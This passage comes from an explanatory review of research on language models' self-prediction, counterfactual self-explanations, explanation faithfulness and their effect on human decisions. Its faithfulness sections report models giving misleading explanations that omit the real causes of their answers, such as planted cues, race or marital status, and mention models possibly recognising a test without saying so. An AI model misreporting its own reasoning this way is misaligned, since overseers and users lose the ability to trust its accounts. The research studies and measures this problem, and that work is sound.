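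| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.9% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 98.7% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 99.8% | 10.3% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70.7% | 67.1% | 18.4% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3% | 51.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 49.6% | 40.3% | 31.8% |

The validity columns show results when the models were asked for the smallest change. Gemma was the worst at comparing distances, yet its validity on the income task was nearly five times that of either DeepSeek model. Poor arithmetic alone also couldn't explain an invalid counterfactual, because a model that misjudged distances but could predict its own answers would still choose a change that altered its answer, even if it was larger than necessary.

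That leaves self-prediction, a model's ability to predict its own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before answering) from DeepSeek-R1 70B on the house-price task and found no explicit attempt at self-prediction. In the traces, the model treats the task as a question about the housing market, noting for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. Such general knowledge gives the right direction for a change, but not the point at which this model's answer flips.

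The researchers then told the model to consider at least five candidates, predict its own answer to each, and adjust. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, or about 30 more houses out of 1,600, and the excess distance grew slightly. Failing to check candidates therefore doesn't fully explain the models' poor results. In one trace, the model proposes reducing the area of a 10,000-square-foot house by 500 square feet, and concludes that its answer would probably flip because area matters a lot for the price. Mayne and colleagues noticed that the self-predictions were often wrong, but didn't measure how often. They suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Some researchers now train models to predict the effect of edits to a prompt.

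Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness when they asked models to disregard facts. They adapted 65 yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, from an existing dataset. Each had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and one that mentioned neither. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model the versions with race and gender, and asked what the model would have answered without knowing them. The correct answer was the one the model gave to the version that mentioned neither.

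Christian and Mazor measured answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". GPT-4.1's ordinary answers, with race and gender included, were on average 3.85 away from its answers without them. When it estimated how it would answer without them, its estimates were 9.24 away. For Qwen the figures were 1.34 and 5.46. The ordinary answers would have been a better guide for users to the models' answers without race and gender than the models' estimates. These figures don't show how many decisions changed, because log-odds exaggerate differences between confident answers. A rise of 3.85, for example, takes a 99% "yes" only to 99.98%.

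The remedy was to let the model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and get a real answer instead of estimating it. But GPT-4.1 used this tool for only 35% of the prompts that asked for an estimate, and Qwen for 8%.

The same remedy should help with counterfactuals. An overshooting counterfactual and the original input lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so a user or a program can repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half in which the answer changes. If only the floor area differs, about five runs are enough to find where the answer changes among its 20 values. The resulting counterfactual is valid and usually much closer to the original input, though changing some other feature might require a smaller change.

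### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the study by Mayne and colleagues date from spring 2025. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-prediction in more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured how often each model showed a given behaviour under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct exam answer in each subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

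The average correlation between a model's predictions about itself and its behaviour was 0.04 when it had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it could see the exact questions. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour better, at 0.28, as did other models' predictions about themselves, at 0.35. The frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying what was peculiar to their own behaviour. These results fit the reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, where the model used general knowledge instead of predicting its own behaviour, although they don't come from a test of counterfactuals.

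Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. In one task, a model had to name a given word of its own response, up to the tenth, without first writing the response out. In another, it had to predict the decision it would reach after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models predicted them. These tasks concern a model's response to an input it has been given, so it can partly work out the response. Finding a minimal counterfactual requires answers to many inputs, which may be why success at these tasks doesn't carry over to finding counterfactuals.

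Laine and colleagues came closer to asking for a boundary when they asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would use in a given situation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested did only slightly better than chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models have special access to their own inner states. For example, it reports that models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

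### Counterfactuals for ordinary text

The minimal counterfactual can be known in tasks with two to four features, but most uses of a language model are unlike these tasks. A letter might contain one obviously decisive fact, which a model could identify more easily than an arbitrary threshold for house prices. The averages also give a 17-year-old with a doctorate the same weight as a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The prompts allowed only the revised data as a response, so models that don't reason before answering couldn't write out a comparison of possible counterfactuals.

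Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, because there are more possible changes to consider. The models they tested did best on the two-feature income task, but the tasks also differ in subject, so this is weak evidence that the number of features made the difference.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on ordinary text. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged how two sentences were logically related. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible to flip its own answer. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion weights, whereas the smallest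 in this study had about one billion.

The edits mostly stayed close to the original texts, but nobody could check whether a smaller one would have worked. A model also needs less self-knowledge to flip its answer about a review than its answer about a house price, since changing "terrible" to "great" would work on almost any model. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first identify the words that mattered, the edits became smaller and more often changed words that people had marked as decisive, but they flipped the answer less often. A person judging these explanations by eye would therefore tend to prefer the less faithful ones.

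In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models a harder task, using 150 multiple-choice medical questions. Each model had to find the smallest realistic change to a patient's case that would make it choose a particular other option. Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts were valid. The rate was 63.3% for MedGemma, a model built for medicine, and averaged about 18% for the other five. In one valid attempt, MedGemma raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a drug. GPT-4o mini changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, but still gave the same answer as before.

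These rates aren't comparable with those of Mayne and colleagues, because in this test the answer had to switch to one chosen option, and the change that produced the switch had to be plausible and limited in scope. Two of the six models tested, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma, judged plausibility, and no doctor checked their judgements.

### Boundaries too large to map

A partial map can still show what kind of boundary a model has. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) studied tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt, without retraining. They gave models a list of points, each with two numbers and a label, and asked for the label of a new point. They mapped the boundary by repeating the question for every point on a 50-by-50 grid, which took 2,500 runs.

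In one task a straight line separated the two labels, as in the loan model. Even with 128 examples, every model tested, including GPT-4o, produced a fragmented boundary, with patches of one answer inside the region of the other. More examples improved accuracy but left the boundary fragmented. Reordering the same examples or swapping the names of the labels changed the boundary. When a boundary is fragmented, a valid counterfactual may fail if the input changes slightly more, as it did for the credit applicant whom the model would approve at 66% of her credit limit but refuse at 55%.

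Llama 3.3 70B's boundary on the income task was far more stable. One likely reason is that the model has background knowledge about age, education and pay, while Zhao and colleagues' numbers had no meaning outside the examples. Their method also quickly becomes impractical, since mapping four features with 50 values each would take 6.25 million runs.

Free-text answers create a further difficulty, because the number of possible outputs is astronomical. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a language model's boundary as the set of inputs for which two complete responses tie as the most probable. For an input x, let y₁ be the most probable response and y₂ the next. The decision potential of x is

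Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))²

The potential is zero on the boundary and grows as the top response becomes more probable relative to the second. If the two responses have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the potential is (log 2)², or about 0.48. Calculating it for a collection of inputs gives a surface whose lowest points mark the boundary, without trying every input.

Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible response, so Liang and colleagues draw K responses at random and use the two most probable ones in the sample. The estimate is exact if the sample contains y₁ and y₂, the two most probable responses overall. If their probabilities are 60% and 30%, ten draws miss one or both less than 3% of the time. They also prove a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many draws.

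Long responses are much harder, because each exact wording has a tiny probability. Liang and colleagues used the estimate from 20,000 draws in place of the true value and found that 10,000 draws kept the error below 64 with 90% confidence. An error of 64 could make an input exactly on the boundary look like one whose top response is about 3,000 times as probable as the next.

The definition also counts a tie between two wordings of the same decision as a boundary, such as "we approve your loan" and "your loan is approved", though the difference doesn't matter to the applicant. Liang and colleagues discuss filtering out similar responses. A low potential means only that the top two responses are nearly tied, and one or both could be refusals. This makes one of their case studies hard to interpret. They find that the surface on harmful prompts is lower and flatter for models that have had safety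 training, and they take this as a sign of a broad preference for refusing.

For a yes/no question, the calculation needs only the probabilities of the two possible first tokens, which are available from a single run if the model's owner reveals them. A potential near zero is a warning that the answer could easily flip, but it doesn't show which change would flip the answer. A high potential doesn't guarantee that the boundary is far away, because a small edit can change the probabilities sharply.

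## Whether an explanation helps an observer predict a language model

Most explanations from a chatbot give reasons for its answer rather than naming a point where the answer would flip. Language models are poor at locating their own decision boundaries, but a reader may still be able to use those reasons to predict the model's answers in other cases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. She was aged 31 to 40, with a bachelor's degree, low pay, an entry-level sales job and at most two years at the company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest reason. Claude pointed to low pay in a junior job for someone of her age and education. If she instead had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years, someone who had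 read GPT-5.2's explanation would correctly expect its answer to change, and someone who had read Claude's would correctly expect its answer to stay the same. Five other language models predicted both answers correctly from these explanations, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

A simulatability test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers. The observer sees an input, the model's answer to it and an altered input, then predicts the model's answer to the altered input, first without the explanation and then with it. Researchers run the model on the altered input to check the predictions. They often call the altered input a counterfactual, whether or not it changes the model's answer.

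The test can also help check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what determined the language model's output. Nobody can observe this directly, but a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related outputs. Earlier tests planted a misleading hint in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Such hints mislead newer models less often, so these tests have fewer cases to measure.

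### Normalized simulatability gain

An observer who is already right 90% of the time has less room to improve than one who is right 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, which means the observer makes a third fewer errors. A gain of 1 means that every prediction became correct, 0 means that accuracy did not change, and a negative gain means that the explanation lowered accuracy.

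The gain is a net figure, so a rise from 70 correct predictions in a hundred to 80 could mean that the explanations corrected ten errors and caused none, or that they corrected twenty and caused ten. The gain also becomes unreliable when the observer is nearly always right without help, because dividing by a very small number magnifies chance differences.

### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. Six contain records about people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a customer will open a deposit account. For these six, the researchers grouped figures such as age into ranges and paired existing records that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids unrealistic combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

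The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five language models acted as observers. Explanations raised the observers' average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 35%. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest normalized gain, but a Gemma model with 4 billion weights had the highest. Size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

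Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model's answers can vary at random. To estimate how many, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question. That gain would be 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved 36% and 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

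Explanations helped less with the driving dilemmas and questions about social stereotypes, where people would most want to know a model's principles, than with diabetes questions. The average gain was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so observers did better if they ignored its explanations. In a separate test on the stereotype questions, the gain was 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B.

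In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this explanation would have expected the same choice when the researchers swapped the men and women, but GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part.

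All five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That label seems too strong for some of them, because the count includes cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway.

In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about as common when the altered record differed in race, sex or age as when it didn't. In the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when the records differed in radiation therapy as when they didn't. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts, rather than concealing a social bias. In one income case, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, although its prediction changed when those features did.

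Explanations from the commercial models helped observers more when the model's stated confidence in its answer was high than when it was medium. For Claude Opus 4.5, the explanation raised observers' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium confidence. But across all 18 models, high stated confidence did not indicate that the answer was correct. High-confidence answers were right 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the few low-confidence answers.

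### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help an observer, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% with the models' own explanations to 31.7% with those from other models.

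The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. The difference appeared in all five model families, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write out their reasoning before answering. But other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The observers mostly learned why a language model might give such an answer, and learned little that was specific to the model they were predicting.

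Some of the benefit may also have come from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When a model's answer had stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, depending on the observer, and in 12% to 20% with one. An observer can achieve such a reduction simply by predicting fewer changes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 altered inputs, 80 leave the model's answer the same and 20 flip it. Without explanations, an observer correctly predicts 50 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, for an accuracy of 66%. Explanations make it less likely to predict a flip, and it then gets 65 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 right. Its accuracy rises to 77%, a normalized gain of 0.32, but it misses twice as many flips. The real observers may have improved on both kinds of input, but overall accuracy can't show whether they did, so anyone interested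 in the decision boundary also needs the accuracy on flipped answers.

### Stronger observers and people

The observers in Mayne and colleagues' study differed a lot in how much they gained.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 |
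| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 |

Gemini 3 Flash did as well without explanations as Gemma 3 27B did with them. A stronger observer can apparently infer much of what an explanation would provide.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found the same pattern with yes/no questions of general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They altered each question in seven ways, for example by replacing a key word, changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact. Explanations raised the prediction accuracy of a weaker observer model by 30 to 32 percentage points on average, and that of a stronger one by 15 to 16. The stronger observer had less to gain because it was already more accurate without them. On questions with an added fact, its unaided accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 40.5% for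 the weaker one.

An accuracy of 40.5% is worse than tossing a coin, probably because observers could decline to guess and this counted as a miss. If so, the explanations produced part of the large gain by making the weaker observer more willing to guess.

The observers in this study also tended to repeat the model's answer to the original question, and explanations generally weakened that tendency. Repetition fell most, by 20 to 30 percentage points, when GPT-4 had answered the original question wrongly and a language model had written the altered one. Mayne and colleagues' observers tended instead to expect too many changes, so explanations don't always push observers in the same direction.

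Hong and Roth also asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 0.05. With so few participants, a rise this small could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The paper's summary describes the volunteers' improvement as consistent, but their accuracy fell slightly on the questions GPT-3.5 had altered and didn't change on those Llama 3.3 had altered.

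The volunteers' comments suggest why explanations helped only sometimes. An explanation helped when it contained a rule that covered the new question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to that question. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The volunteer had guessed correctly before reading the explanation.

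Language models were poor substitutes for these volunteers. On the same yes/no questions, a language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Large gains for automated observers are therefore weak evidence that people would gain as much.

### Finding causes in real conversations

Short records about patients and employees are unlike most conversations with a chatbot. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and tests what caused it. The pipeline runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an odd behaviour. It then edits the prompt to test possible causes, typically in 10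 to 15 experiments. After each edit, the model responds another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, giving 2 to 9 in the example the researchers quote, because it relied on what the parameter names suggested. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

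The statement "With neutral parameter names, the model would almost always have given the right range" is a valid counterfactual explanation of ordinary text, as the 30 new responses show. An investigation like this costs roughly one to two dollars, which a chatbot's developer could easily afford for a puzzling case but not for every answer.

Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments to test whether tools that read a model's internal activations help an observer. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

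The observer's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The observer scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, and no tool improved on that.

| Extra information about Gemma 3 27B | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle (answers questions about activations) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
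| Natural-language autoencoder (describes activations in words) | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder (splits activations into labelled features) | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that had changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel, because it had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. Before seeing the autoencoder's descriptions, the observer correctly judged that changing the default would change the behaviour. The descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the observer to conclude that the edit would make no difference.

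The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model. In those studies, an investigator could look in the activations for a concept that appeared nowhere in the conversation. In the natural cases, the cause was usually in the prompt, where the observer could read it.

The result covers only behaviour with a fairly clear cause, because the researchers filtered out vague and unstable cases. They also point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. The failure matters more for questions that nobody can settle this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. There is less reason to rely on the tools for those questions if they add nothing in cases that people can check.

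### Training models to predict and explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion weights, to answer yes or no to claims about how an edit would affect their own behaviour. Both became much better at this, and they also improved on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool and on planted hints, neither of which had appeared in the training data. For example, the smaller model judged moral disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, it always answered yes to the claim that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the claim was true and 9% of those where it was false.

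The training doesn't seem to have given the models special insight into themselves. On the real conversations and the safety tests, they only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the same text but had no training on their behaviour. A Llama model trained on examples of the smaller Qwen model's behaviour predicted that model as well as the Qwen model predicted itself, and the Qwen model trained on Llama's behaviour predicted Llama as well as Llama did. This seems to conflict with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, but they compared written explanations, whereas this test compared yes/no predictions after training.

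Training the models to write free-form explanations made the larger one more accurate at recognising whether a planted hint had caused its answer, from 59% to 68%, but didn't improve the smaller one. On real conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer, and these were often wrong.

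Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for writing reasoning before their answers that let an observer predict the model's answer to an altered question. In one version, the original question included a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the altered question left it out. The model did well if its reasoning mentioned the cue's influence when the cue had changed its answer, and didn't claim any influence otherwise. The training didn't penalise the model for following the cue.

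The training raised the observer's score on these planted cues by 35 points. The score combines the share of influenced answers the observer detects with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears. The observer's accuracy on more general alterations, such as changing "most" to "least", rose by only 2 points. The two scales differ, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. With a planted cue, the observer only needs to learn from the reasoning whether the cue mattered, whereas a general alteration can involve anything in the question. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer instead of for one, so the models had apparently learned a fairly narrow habit.

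### Why the studies disagree

The form of the input is one likely reason. A record has a short list of features, and an explanation that identifies the important ones applies directly to another record with the same features. A question in ordinary language can change in ways that the explanation would not normally cover. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", but couldn't tell what the model would answer when a condition changed.

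The choice of alterations matters at least as much, because a researcher could make explanations look much more or less useful by choosing different ones. In Mayne and colleagues' data, the gain for Qwen 3 32B shrank as the maximum number of features that could differ between records rose from one to three and then to five. Hase and Potts kept only general alterations where the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, which removed cases the observer could have predicted just by answering the question. Across Hong and Roth's seven kinds of alteration, the volunteers' accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%.

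Results also vary with the form of the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared two forms: feature attributions put into words, and the reasons the models themselves gave. Three small models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table gives the range across the three models.

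| Explanation shown to the observer | Change in exactly correct predictions, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential feature, in a language model's wording | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

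Fluent wording didn't make an attribution more useful, and a plain template that quoted a whole sentence did quite well. The most surprising result is that the reasoning written before the answer did well. In the earlier study by Hong and Roth, such reasoning was no better than reasons written afterwards. For the Qwen models in Mayne and colleagues' study, it was worse than an explanation meant for the user that was about a fifth as long.

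The reading task probably favours long reasoning because the reasoning discusses the same passage as the next question. In one example, the reasoning noted that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question asked when that office was founded. The observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that wasn't specific to Llama.

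No study varied the inputs, alterations, observers and explanations together, so nobody knows how much each affects the results. But a gain measured with a weak automated observer on similar records shouldn't be expected to hold for a person reading about an ordinary conversation.

### Whether these tests can measure faithfulness

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' self-explanations. Many of these tests alter an input and compare the answers, assuming that similar inputs get similar answers if and only if the model reasons similarly about them. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the prompt. For example, models can go on predicting whether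 a review is favourable after every word expressing an opinion is removed. Altered text written by a language model may also contain hidden patterns that other models pick up.

Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they regard it as rooted in other concepts. Their objections still apply to it, since a prediction can fail because the model's answer is unstable, even when the explanation was good. The design of the recent experiments is the best reply to these objections. Karvonen and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times and counted only large changes as effects. They also had an agent carry out each edit again from a description, and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that didn't hold up. Mayne and colleagues mostly used existing records instead of generated text, and estimated how many errors came from randomness. When they reworded the prompt for Qwen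 3 32B in three ways, its normalized gain stayed between 26% and 30%.

Some of the instability should also count against an explanation. If a comma can reverse a decision but the explanation mentions only income, the reader has learned less about the model than she thinks.

A false explanation can lead to correct predictions, so an observer's success doesn't show that the explanation is true. Suppose a bank's language model refuses applicants because of their postcode but gives low income as the reason. If people in the refused postcodes usually have low incomes, an observer who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. This is more likely when the observer is tested on existing records, since they contain few people with a high income and a refused postcode. To expose the false reason, the bank would have to change only an applicant's postcode and run the model again,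 even if hardly any real applicants have that combination of income and postcode.

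## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

A doctor or loan officer who takes advice from a model wants her own decision to be right, and may not care much about predicting the model's next answer. An explanation can help her by making her more likely to follow the model when it is right or overrule it when it is wrong, and researchers can test for both effects.

### The standard design

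A typical experiment compares people working alone, people who see a model's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two groups' decisions.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinical research, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in each of three ways: alone, with a model's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation from SmoothGrad, which highlighted the parts of the scan that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the explanation added. The difference between the last two figures was too small to distinguish from chance, so comparing only 82.5% with 88.5% would wrongly credit the explanation with the improvement that came from the prediction.

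Many experiments also record people's answers before they see the advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people each answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The table shows the counts of their answers.

| AI's suggestion | Person's first answer | Right after the suggestion | Wrong after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
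| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 281 |
| Wrong | Right | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

A researcher who saw only the final answers would find 358 wrong answers after wrong suggestions, and might blame the AI for all of them. But in 264 of those cases the person was wrong before the AI suggested anything. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two rates that avoid this mistake:

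errors corrected = (wrong first answers changed to match right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

right answers kept = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

In the diabetes experiment, people corrected 200 of 481 errors (42%) and kept 109 of 203 right answers (54%). A good explanation should raise at least one of these rates without lowering the other. Chen and colleagues then added explanations and other aids, but only 18 people saw each kind, and the paper reports contradictory results about which kinds improved accuracy.

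Trust needs to be measured separately from reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as what people do with the advice. A busy doctor may follow a system she distrusts because she has no time to check it. They reviewed 22 experiments that directly measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They classed the intervention's effect as positive in seven experiments, negative in five, and unclear or absent in six. The interventions included more than explanations, and almost all the experiments used novices.

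### More agreement with right and wrong answers alike

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them spot the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and is right about 80 out of 100. A loan officer sees each prediction before giving her own yes-or-no answer. Without explanations, she agrees with 70% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, so she is right about 56 of the first 80 applicants and 10 of the other 20, or 66 in all.

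Now the bank adds explanations, and she becomes 10 percentage points more likely to agree with any prediction, right or wrong. She is right in 64 of the 80 cases where the prediction is right and 8 of the 20 where it is wrong, or 72 in all. Her accuracy has risen by 6 points, but her overreliance has also risen, from 50% of wrong predictions to 60%. She would get 80 right if she accepted every prediction.

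In general, if an explanation raises agreement by d in both cases, and the model is right in a share a of cases, accuracy changes by

d · a − d · (1 − a) = d · (2a − 1)

The change in accuracy is zero if the model is right half the time and negative if it is right less often. If the bank's model is right about only 40% of self-employed applicants, the same explanations lower the officer's accuracy for that group by 2 percentage points. An average over all applicants would not show this drop.

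*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as people, such as judging whether a review was favourable. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

### Clinicians advised by biased models

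In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. Their trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

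Each clinician was to diagnose two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university.

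About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. For the model biased by age, the heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia. A clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the prediction.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

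| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

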